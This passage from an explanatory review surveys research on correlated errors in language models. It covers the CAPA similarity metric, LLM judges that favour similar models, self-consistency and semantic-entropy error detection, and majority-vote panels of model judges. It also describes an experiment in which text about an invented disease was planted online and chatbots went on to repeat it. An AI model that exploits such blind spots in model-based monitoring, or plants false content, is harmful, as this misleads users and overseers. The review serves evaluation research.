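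If the two models with 90% accuracy from the earlier example are certain of every answer and each question has four options, their expected agreement is 0.81 + 0.01/3, or about 0.813. Both models are right on 86% of questions, and both are wrong on 6%.

| When both models are wrong | Observed agreement | CAPA | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| they always give the same answer | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| they give the same answer half the time | 0.89 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
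| they never give the same answer | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.56 |

CAPA distinguishes these cases, while κ does not. But CAPA is still positive in the last row, where the models share no wrong answers, because they are right together more often than chance predicts.

A drawback of using probabilities is that CAPA reflects how confident the models are as well as how far their mistakes overlap. Suppose two identical models give the correct answer a probability of 0.7 on every two-option question. Observed and expected agreement are both 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, so CAPA is 0. This makes sense if the models sample their answers from these probabilities, but if each always gives its most probable answer, their answers never differ.

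### Judges, training and capability

Goel and colleagues designed CAPA to study language models that grade or train other language models. In one experiment, nine models judged written answers by 39 models to 8,707 questions, without seeing the correct answers. The researchers measured similarity separately, on multiple-choice versions of the questions. Judges accepted more answers from models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, since better models give more correct answers. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

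As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama had scored 51% on the multiple-choice questions and the smaller Qwen model 41%. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it grades is likely to accept the wrong answer, so using a different model as judge does not by itself prevent this.

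Similarity also mattered in *weak-to-strong training*, in which a small model labels examples and researchers use its labels to train a larger one. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the small models' 79.2%. The gains were larger on tasks where the two models were less alike, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy.

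One possible reason is that a small model that makes different mistakes can correct some of the larger model's. To check, the researchers trained another copy of each larger model on the correct labels, then looked at test questions that this copy got wrong but the small model got right. The larger model trained on the small model's labels answered 42% of these correctly, compared with about 12% of the questions that both the copy and the small model got wrong. The larger model had therefore learned something from the small model's labels that it was unlikely to show otherwise.

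In the third experiment, Goel and colleagues sorted 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models had higher CAPA, which is the most worrying result for anyone who relies on comparison. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. The trend was steeper among models trained to follow instructions, perhaps because developers had used similar data for this training.

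If the trend continues, models will become worse checks on each other just as their mistakes become harder for people to notice. More accurate models may also be more confident, and that alone could raise CAPA, but similar trends appeared with other measures. The evidence is only correlational, and it comes from multiple-choice questions and models far behind today's best.

### Choosing a measure

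Researchers also use three simpler measures. The *correlation of error indicators* is the correlation between two models' scores, where a model scores 1 on each item it gets wrong and 0 on each item it gets right. It equals κ when the models are equally accurate. *Double fault* is the share of all items that both models get wrong, and the *co-failure rate* extends double fault to a whole pool of models. *Agreement when both are wrong* is how often two models give the same wrong answer, among the items both get wrong.

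A tester who compares two models mainly needs to know how many of model A's errors the comparison will miss. That share is

double fault × agreement when both are wrong ÷ A's error rate.

Suppose the two models with 90% accuracy give the same wrong answer on half of the inputs that both get wrong. The comparison then misses 0.06 × 0.5 ÷ 0.10 = 30% of A's errors. The table shows the value of each measure for this pair.

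| Measure | Value | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Error consistency (κ) | 0.56 | whether the wrong answers match |
| Correlation of error indicators | 0.56 | whether the wrong answers match |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 50% | how often both are wrong, and how many matches chance would produce |
| Double fault | 6% | whether the wrong answers match, and how many joint errors chance would produce |
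| CAPA, with four options | 0.41 | whether the agreement comes from right answers or wrong ones |

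## How often do language models make the same mistake, and why?

When two language models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found this in hundreds of models, and later studies have found it in newer ones. The cause is harder to establish, because faulty questions, hard questions and flaws in the models can all produce this pattern.

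### Hundreds of models on the same questions

Kim and colleagues used two public leaderboards, one from the AI company Hugging Face and the other Stanford's HELM. For each pair of models, they calculated how often the models gave the same answer when both were wrong.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Options per question | usually 10 | 4 |
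| Same answer when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Rate if wrong answers were random | 13% | 33% |

When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer more often than they would have at random in every pair on Hugging Face's leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on HELM. Some of the closest matches were between related models, but a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public connection between them.

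Kim and colleagues also calculated how often two models agreed on questions that at least one of them got wrong, which is closer to what a tester needs to know. For a typical pair from different companies, agreement was about 24% on both leaderboards. The answers differed on the other 76%, so comparing them would have revealed an error.

In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations and treated the gap between a model's rating and theirs as the model's error. The errors of two models from different companies typically had a correlation of about 0.65. Part of this correlation may come from the human ratings, which are matters of opinion and are used to calculate both models' errors.

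### Company, architecture and accuracy

Kim and colleagues used a regression to find which pairs of models agree most often when both are wrong. The regression estimates how much each feature of a pair adds to this agreement. The table gives the effects in percentage points.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Typical unrelated pair | 40% | 60% |
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | no data |
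| Both models one standard deviation more accurate | +5.0 | +13.6 |

On HELM, two models from different companies that are both well above average in accuracy therefore give the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions they both get wrong. This fits Goel and colleagues' finding that similarity rises with accuracy. The trend is weaker on questions that at least one model got wrong, where the same increase in accuracy raises agreement by about 8 points on HELM and 2 on Hugging Face. In the résumé data, more accurate models also had more similar errors, but the effect of sharing a company was too small to distinguish from chance.

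### When one model marks another

Shared errors distort the results when a tester marks models against the answers of another model, the judge. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a weaker model answers 60 of those 80 correctly and no others. Both are wrong on the remaining 20. If they give the same wrong answer to 12 of these, the weaker model scores 72 instead of 60.

A stronger model loses marks instead. Suppose it answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, including the 80 that the judge got right. The judge marks its other ten correct answers wrong, so even if it repeats the judge's mistake on six of the ten questions it missed, it scores only 86.

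Kim and colleagues found that judges from several companies overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own company, and underrated more accurate ones. They recommend using true answers to measure this distortion for each pair of judge and model.

They also simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the employers had picked at random. Some of these applicants may have been poor candidates for every job, so shared errors may explain only part of the difference.

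### Newer models

Kim and colleagues' models date from about 2024 or earlier. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. The models ranged from the August 2024 Command R to Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.2. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

The 87% figure is probably not comparable with the 60% on HELM. Manrique and colleagues don't give the rate expected by chance, which depends on how they took the average. If 87% is the average share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, two models guessing at random would score 67%, because even when they choose different options, one of them counts as having chosen the most popular.

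*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, two models' wrong answers matched up to 3.2 times as often as they would if models spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) tested 32 models, including Grok 4.6, on judging whether one sentence follows from another. On one dataset, all 32 disagreed with the human label on 38 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been far below one.

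Models from 2026 therefore still shared errors, but none of these studies included the strongest public models available at the end of that year. The figures also come from different tests and measures, so they can't show whether the overlap has grown.

Other results show much less overlap. *HalluScore* (2026) compared the questions on which models made up facts. GPT-5 overlapped with most other models on less than 35% of these questions, while two DeepSeek models overlapped with each other on 66%. GPT-5 also made fewer errors, which alone can lower its overlap with models that make many.

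How often models fail on the same questions also depends on the task. *Feedback Friction* (2025) took the questions that at least one of three Llama models got wrong and measured the share that all three got wrong. The share was 36% on a mathematics competition, though that figure came from only 14 questions. It was 7% on graduate-level science and under 1% on five-digit multiplication, so even models from one company can make largely separate mistakes.

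### Correlated forecasts

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) looked for shared errors in forecasts by three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models estimated the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. A model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. Some models might have learned the outcomes in training, but the average was 0.78 after excluding the questions where this seemed likely.

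These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because both models' errors contain the same outcome. Suppose half the events happen, and two forecasters pick every probability at random between 0 and 1. The variance of the outcomes is 1/4 and the variance of each set of forecasts is 1/12. The errors have only the outcome in common, so their correlation is

(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75.

Two forecasters who ignore the questions would therefore have nearly the same correlation as the three models. Spiro compares the result with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 reported for human forecasters, but that comparison is fair only if those figures also come from yes-or-no events. A clearer sign of a shared bias is that all three models overestimated how likely events were, by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points on average.

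### Do wrong answer keys explain the overlap?

If the answer key is wrong and two models both give the right answer, the test records them as making the same mistake. This can make accurate models appear to share more errors than weak ones. The table gives an example with 1,000 four-option questions, in which the models' real errors match only by chance.

| | Two strong models | Two weak models |
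|---|---|---|
| Key is wrong, both models are right | 50 | 25 |
| Both models are really wrong | 60 | 300 |
| Real errors that match by chance | 20 | 100 |
| Measured agreement when both are "wrong" | 70 of 110 (64%) | 125 of 325 (38%) |

HELM's questions come from MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) examined 5,984 MMLU questions. An earlier recheck of their answer keys had flagged 374 of them (6.25%). Models did much worse on the flagged questions, as one would expect if those keys were wrong.

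Kim and colleagues used the leaderboards' answer keys without correcting them. Their regressions imply that a typical pair of models on HELM gave the same wrong answer to about 10% of all questions and different wrong answers to another 6%. For wrong keys alone to produce this, about 6.5% of the questions would need a wrong key, and both models would have to answer all of those correctly. That is slightly more than the share the recheck flagged, so wrong keys could explain much of the overlap on HELM but probably not all of it. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, the required share is about 13%.

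Other researchers have checked their answer keys directly. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between different small models' errors on rough numerical estimates. The researchers flagged 5.5% of the key's answers as possibly wrong. Removing those items changed the average error per item by only 5.3%, so they concluded that wrong keys were not the main cause of the shared errors.

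Manrique and colleagues examined why ten questions were the hardest for their models. One contained a contradictory answer option, two depended on a document that the models were not given, and one concerned a court ruling too recent to be in their training data. Others were ambiguous or involved contested doctrine. Counting every joint failure as a shared misconception would therefore attribute too much of the failure to the models.

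A unanimous vote against the answer key does not prove that the key is wrong. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports a hand check of three suspect questions, which found independent support for a wrong key in only one. Another question was ambiguous, and the third listed the same wrong option twice.

### Hard questions and forced matches

More accurate models get the easy questions right, so the questions they fail are harder and may have more tempting wrong options. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't correct for this. Goel and colleagues found that difficulty explained little of a similar trend in their data.

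Tieman and Markou corrected for tempting options by using the other 36 models as a baseline. If most of those models' wrong answers to a question are option C, it is not unusual for two models to both choose C. Most pairs still shared more errors than this baseline predicted, but the excess was modest. On a scale like that of κ, with the baseline in place of chance, the averages were between 0.09 and 0.17, depending on how similarly the models wrote.

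The baseline assumes that a model is equally likely to fail every question, so even this excess may partly reflect the difficulty of the questions. The baseline also discounts some agreement that should count. If all 38 models have learned the same falsehood, the method treats their agreement as normal for that question, although a tester who compared any two of them would miss the error.

Some wrong answers to multiple-choice questions also match because there are few wrong options. On a yes-or-no question, two models that are both wrong always agree. Models may also favour a particular letter. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, rotated the options and found that the strongest pattern in 24 models' results, apart from overall skill, followed the letters rather than the questions. That pattern depended mainly on one very small model, and only a marginal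 pattern remained when Ali required models to answer a question correctly in every rotation to get credit.

In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 nano and two small open models on 1,500 four-option picture questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 64–74% of the time. A preference for certain answer letters can't explain this overlap. When the researchers shuffled the models' answers between questions, which kept each model's preferences but broke the link to particular questions, the rate fell to 26–27%.

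Models also make the same mistakes when they are not choosing from fixed options, as with the numerical estimates and invented software. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) studied code in which models referred to parts of packages that do not exist. Of the invented modules, 55% came from more than one model, compared with only 25% of the other inventions. These matches are unlikely to be chance, since the number of possible names is almost unlimited.

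### Tempting wrong answers

Some shared errors come from how people write the questions. *ADAGE* (2026), a test of analogical reasoning, included several kinds of wrong option. In Arabic, options that closely resembled the right answer attracted 34% of the errors, and options chosen at random attracted 27%. In Amharic, where the models did little better than chance, the errors were spread almost evenly across the kinds of wrong option.

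A model may therefore need to have learned something about a subject before a wrong answer can mislead it. This would help explain why more accurate models agree more often when they are wrong. It also makes the effect of a misleading option hard to separate from the effect of training, because an option may mislead only models trained on similar text.

### The same text, or another model's output

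Most large models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, which contain many false statements. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that models can reproduce errors from their training data. If the same falsehood appears in several companies' data, their models could all repeat it.

In one experiment, a researcher invented an eye condition called bixonimania and planted text about it online. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake*, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT were treating it as real by April 2024. Because the condition was made up, the planted text must have been the source. But chatbots can also find text by searching the web, so the experiment doesn't prove that the models learned the error in training.

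Other evidence that training data causes shared mistakes is only correlational. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the world's writing systems, and all four gave the same wrong answer to 172. The researchers attribute these errors to shared training text, but they did not vary that text. Spiro found that the models' biases on five subjects had a correlation of 0.87 with those of human forecasters before ChatGPT existed. This fits with models absorbing biases from human writing, but five subjects are too few to settle the question.

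Companies also train models on the output of other models, a method called *distillation*. *ErrOPD* (2026) tested whether this passes on a specific mistake. The researchers trained one model, the teacher, to cut some lists short after the seventh item, then used it to train a second model, the student. The teacher made the mistake in 2.25% of samples. Under a training rule that penalises the student for neglecting anything the teacher might write, the student made it in about 1.5% of samples. Under a rule that mainly penalises the student for writing what the teacher would not, the student never made it in 6,400 samples.

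This shows that distillation can cause a shared error and that the choice of rule can prevent it, at least when the mistake is rare. It doesn't show how many of the errors shared by commercial models arose this way.

### Shared components and later training

*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) gives some of the clearest evidence that systems make the same mistakes because they share a component. The researchers compared Ultravox, which takes speech as input, with a system that transcribes the speech and passes the text to Llama-3.1-8B, the language model inside Ultravox. When both misclassified a news story, they chose the same wrong category 96% of the time. In 81% of these shared errors, the transcription was correct, so the mistake came later. Pairs of systems with the same language model consistently matched more often than pairs with different ones.

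These systems share a trained model as well as a design. The same is probably true of many pairs in Kim and colleagues' data, because the Hugging Face leaderboard they used includes many adaptations of the same base models. The effect they found for architecture may therefore come from shared training rather than architecture.

*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) compared text-generating models with RoBERTa, an older kind of model that researchers train on labelled examples of the task. The text-generating models' errors overlapped more with each other than with RoBERTa's. Because RoBERTa differs from them in both design and training, the comparison can't show which difference matters more.

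Choosing models from different families may reduce shared errors only a little. The study of numerical estimates found no clear difference between pairs from the same family and other pairs. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found average error correlations of 0.36 within families and 0.26 between them, for true-or-false judgements read from the models' internal activity.

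There is the least evidence about *post-training*, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Spiro suggests that similar post-training could make models' forecasts alike, but does not test this. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose faster with accuracy among instruction-trained models, which also suggests that post-training could make models more alike. But *Why Language Models Hallucinate* cites evidence that post-training reduces some common misconceptions, so post-training could also remove errors that models would otherwise share.

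## Does a model that always gives the same answer know it is right?

A tester with only one language model can still compare answers, because the model may answer the same question differently each time. Models pick each word partly at random, and a setting called *temperature* controls how often they pick less likely words. Asking a question repeatedly is a simple metamorphic test, in which the follow-up input is a copy of the source input and the answers should match. Developers often also treat matching answers as a sign that the model is right.

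### From a vote to a measure of confidence

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced repeated sampling as a way to get better answers. The user asks the model to reason through the same problem step by step many times, then keeps the most common final answer. The idea is that several lines of reasoning lead to the right answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong ones. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), keeping the most common of 40 answers raised the score of PaLM-540B, an early Google model, on a set of maths problems from 56.5% to 74.4%.

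A vote can succeed even if most samples are wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and each of 14 wrong answers 5% of the time. The right answer wins a vote over many samples. But if one wrong answer comes up 40% of the time, such a vote is almost never right, even though a single sample is still right 30% of the time.

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) found that this second case is common when small models answer hard questions. He tested two models on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Voting over 64 samples lowered the chance of a correct answer on 57% of the questions for one model and 66% for the other, although it slightly raised the average accuracy of both.

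The term *self-consistency* also refers to the share of samples that give the most common answer, which many systems use as a confidence score. For written answers, this share depends on which wordings count as the same. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, proposed measuring the spread of meanings instead of words. As *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes the procedure, a second program puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. In the simple version in *HalluScan* (2026), *semantic entropy* is then

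*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ,

where *p*ₖ is the share of samples in group *k*. It is 0 if all the samples mean the same thing, and it rises as they spread over more meanings. The table shows three possible results of asking a model 50 times for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra.

| Answers in 50 samples | Most common answer | Self-consistency | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra 48, Sydney 1, Melbourne 1 | right | 96% | 0.20 |
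| Sydney 48, Canberra 1, Melbourne 1 | wrong | 96% | 0.20 |
| Canberra 20, Sydney 15, Melbourne 15 | right | 40% | 1.09 |

The first two rows have identical scores because neither formula uses the correct answer. By both measures, the model in the second row looks far more reliable than the one in the third. More samples would only give a better estimate of how often the model outputs "Sydney".

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to catch *confabulations*, wrong answers that are arbitrary and so tend to change from sample to sample. They did not design it to catch mistakes that the model repeats.

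### Errors that survive every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied these repeated mistakes. They took a model's *greedy* answer, the one it gives when it always picks the most likely next word, and drew 15 more samples at a temperature of 0.5. They called a wrong greedy answer a *self-consistent error* if all 15 samples had the same meaning, and an inconsistent error if any sample differed.

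In tests of nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors on trivia and science questions, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Repeated sampling would therefore catch a smaller share of the larger models' errors.

The researchers then tested four types of error detector on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions. Each score is an *AUROC*, the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

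| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the words in the answer | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe of the model's hidden states | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe that also reads a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy fails here almost by definition, because if every sample has the same meaning, the entropy is 0 and no correct answer can score lower. The other results are more informative because the definition didn't require those detectors to do worse. The *probe* is a small classifier that the researchers trained on labelled answers, using the model's *hidden states*, the numbers inside the model as it processes text. The probe's lower score suggests that self-consistent errors resemble correct answers even inside the model.

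To improve on this, Tan and colleagues passed the first model's answer to a second model, trained another probe on the second model's hidden states, and combined the two scores. This improved detection of self-consistent errors for all four models on both sets of questions. It can work because different models often repeat different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This doesn't contradict the high overlap between models' errors in other studies, because those studies counted only questions that both models got wrong.

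The second model was usually larger, so part of the improvement probably came from the extra knowledge it contained. When Qwen2.5-72B checked the 7-billion-parameter version, the best setting did not use the smaller model's hidden states. But second models with only 3 billion parameters also helped a little. The method needs labelled answers for training and access to both models' hidden states.

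### GPT-4.1's confident mistakes

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how well self-consistency predicts correctness when the samples don't all agree. It used 265,000 samples from three sizes of GPT-4.1, with 50 samples for each run of a question. The questions came from GPQA Diamond and AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers.

Across 12 combinations of model, prompt and test, the correlation between self-consistency and a correct majority answer ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, so agreement was always some evidence of correctness. But the correlation was weakest for the largest model, GPT-4.1. On GPQA, at least 80% of this model's samples agreed in 77% of the runs. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those runs, compared with 52% of all runs, so keeping only the high-agreement answers barely reduced the error rate.

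GPT-4.1 was also more consistent than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini on the same questions, with an average self-consistency of 0.89 compared with 0.82. But GPT-4.1's majority answers were right slightly less often.

Some of the agreement was on an option's letter rather than its content. Ding shuffled the options in 48 questions and checked whether the content of the most common answer stayed the same. It stayed the same in only 56% of the questions for GPT-4.1 and 35% for GPT-4.1 mini. A metamorphic relation that shuffles the options can therefore expose some errors that repeated sampling misses.

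These figures have several weaknesses. The main data came from 53 students in a graduate course, who wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions. Some of GPQA's answer keys may be wrong, and GPT-4.1 is now an old model that doesn't reason at length before answering. Ding repeated part of the comparison with recorded model versions and again found that GPT-4.1 was more consistent than the mini version but not more accurate. In a test of newer models that used only 48 questions, each sampled ten times, 36% of Claude Opus 4.7's high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 20% for the cheaper Sonnet 4.6.

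### Newer models

Agreement means more when a model is usually right. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a contract supports, contradicts or does not mention a given statement. They tested one statement against each of 93 contracts, three times in each of four request formats. The models included Jev, a system that chooses from fixed options.

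| Model | Accuracy over all responses | Same answer all 12 times | Correct when all 12 matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85% | 82% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 80% | 77% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81% | 83% | 86% |
| Jev | 75% | 90% | 80% |

Every model was more accurate on questions where it always gave the same answer than it was overall. But the most consistent of the four models, Jev, was also the least accurate. In a smaller test with 30 contracts, GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer every time for 28, and six of those answers were wrong. Sonnet 5 was consistent on 25, and one of those answers was wrong.

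In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions, most of them from professional exams. They changed each question in up to ten ways, such as rewording or translating it, and scored how consistent the answers were.

In their counts, about 34% of the low-consistency answers were wrong, compared with 6% of the high-consistency ones. Keeping only the high-consistency answers would cut the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. But 60% of the errors would remain, because nearly 90% of the answers were highly consistent.

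Voting can still help strong models. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) sampled five answers to each of 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. Voting raised GPT-5's accuracy from 97.3% to 99.0%, correcting 18 wrong first answers without making any right ones wrong. This removed nearly two-thirds of the errors, though Ku calls the gain negligible. The first answers may have been unusually poor, however, since GPT-5 scored 98.8% with single answers in another run. The leading models typically gave the same wrong answer all five times on the questions they missed, so more votes would not have helped.

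### Why samples repeat a mistake

Eckhardt and Lee's analysis of joint failures also applies to repeated samples from one model. The samples are drawn separately, but if the model favours a wrong answer to a question, most of them will give that answer.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested how much of the agreement this explains. They used some runs to estimate how often a model gave each answer to a question, then simulated independent samples with those probabilities. For five newer open models, the simulations reproduced essentially all the agreement found in other runs where the vote was wrong. In Ding's data, the simulations reproduced 81–93% of it on GPQA and 59–78% on AIME, and differences between individual runs could account for the rest.

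Post-training may strengthen these preferences without correcting them. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer to one question 60% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time. On another question, it gives the right answer 90% of the time. Training that *sharpens* the model makes likely answers even more likely. One simple way to represent this is to raise each probability to the eighth power and rescale:

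- On the first question, the odds in favour of the wrong answer rise from 1.5 to 1 to about 26 to 1, so the model now gives it 96% of the time, or in about 48 of 50 samples.
- On the second question, the model now gives the right answer almost every time.

A large vote gives the same two answers as before, one wrong and one right, so its accuracy hasn't changed. But self-consistency has risen from 60% to 96% for the wrong answer and from 90% to nearly 100% for the right one, so the tester has lost most of the warning. Lowering the temperature has a similar effect, so some of Tan and colleagues' self-consistent errors might have varied at a higher temperature.

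Ding suggests that post-training made GPT-4.1 overconfident in this way, and cites OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 as evidence that post-training can have such effects. But he did not compare GPT-4.1 before and after post-training, so the cause remains uncertain.

A related experiment in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) isolates the effect of written reasoning by using two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without it, so the weights stay the same. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when the model reasoned. For the smaller model on a set of maths problems, the probability of a match rose from 38% to 51%. Agreement became a slightly worse guide to correctness on these problems, with its AUROC falling from 0.95 to 0.92, though that is still a strong signal. The models also made fewer errors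 when they reasoned.

### When agreement is useful

Agreement predicts correctness best when it varies between questions and there are many possible wrong answers. In Ding's data, its correlation with correctness was 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME, where the answer could be any whole number from 0 to 999, and 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA, which has four options per question. Agreement is least useful when a model is weak in the subject. The weaker of Bahuguna's two models was right on 29% of the questions where at least three-quarters of its samples agreed, and on 30% of those where fewer than half did.

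As in other consistency tests, disagreement is the more dependable signal, so a tester can have a person check the questions on which samples differ. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) found that agreement between samples predicted wrong votes much better than the uncertainty within a single answer did. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that combining agreement with the model's stated confidence worked better with two samples than either signal alone did with many more.

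Agreement can also save computing time. Ding simulated a rule that stops sampling once a clear majority appears. It used 60% fewer samples on average than taking all 50, with the same error rate. This works even if the majority is wrong, because further samples would rarely change the result.

Using agreement to approve answers without checking them is much riskier. The error rate among high-agreement answers was 6% in the finance study and 48% for GPT-4.1 on GPQA, and a tester could not have predicted which rate to expect from self-consistency alone. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova recommend measuring this error rate on a small labelled sample before relying on agreement in a new subject.

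## How much does a vote or a panel of models add?

Asking one model many times cannot correct a mistake that is its most common answer, so developers often take a majority vote among several different models or use a panel of them to judge another model's output. The case for this goes back to the *jury theorem*, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If every voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, the majority becomes more accurate as the panel grows, approaching 100%. Nine independent judges who each answer 68% of yes-or-no questions correctly would reach about 87% by majority vote. Real panels gain much less because their members' errors overlap, as they did in votes among separately written programs.

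### How many independent judges is a panel worth?

Score each judge 1 on an item it gets wrong and 0 on an item it gets right. The average of these scores is the share of the panel that is wrong on that item. The *effective number of judges*, n_eff, is the number of independent judges whose average would vary as much as the real panel's does. The formula follows in three steps:

1. Suppose there are *k* judges, each judge's scores have variance σ², and the correlation between two judges' scores averages φ. The variance of the total is *k*σ² + *k*(*k* − 1)φσ², because it contains *k* variances and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances.
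2. Dividing by *k*² gives the variance of the average, σ²[1 + (*k* − 1)φ]/*k*.
3. For *n* independent judges, the variance would be σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives

n_eff = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

If the correlation φ is 0, the panel is equivalent to *k* independent judges, and if φ is 1, it is equivalent to one. As *k* grows, n_eff approaches 1/φ, so with a φ of 0.4, even a thousand judges would be equivalent to no more than 2.5 independent ones.

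Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct. The errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so

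n_eff = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 ≈ 2.18.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the product of their error rates would predict about 0.04 such items. The judges were unanimous on 319 items and correct on 290 of them. On the other 29, they all gave the same wrong label, so comparing their answers would not have revealed the error. A unanimous verdict was therefore wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% under independence.

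Kohli repeated the test on two similar datasets and on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses.

| | First dataset (MNLI) | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy predicted if independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Accuracy of the panel | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |

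The panel did clearly worse than its best member on three of the four datasets and tied with it on the fourth. But a tester needs labels to find out which judge is best, so a tester without them might still prefer the panel to a judge picked at random.

None of the obvious remedies helped much. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or raising the temperature left n_eff between 2.15 and 2.18, and asking for written reasoning lowered it to 1.94. Keeping only the best judge from each family gave an n_eff of 1.93. Weighting the votes by accuracy, or by error rates estimated from the votes themselves, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the prediction for independent judges.

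Some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, n_eff rose only to 2.67. How hard people find an item also explains little of the overlap. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement, the average correlation fell to 0.06. Difficulty could still be a cause, because models may find different items hard than people do.

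### More accurate judges, fewer effective votes

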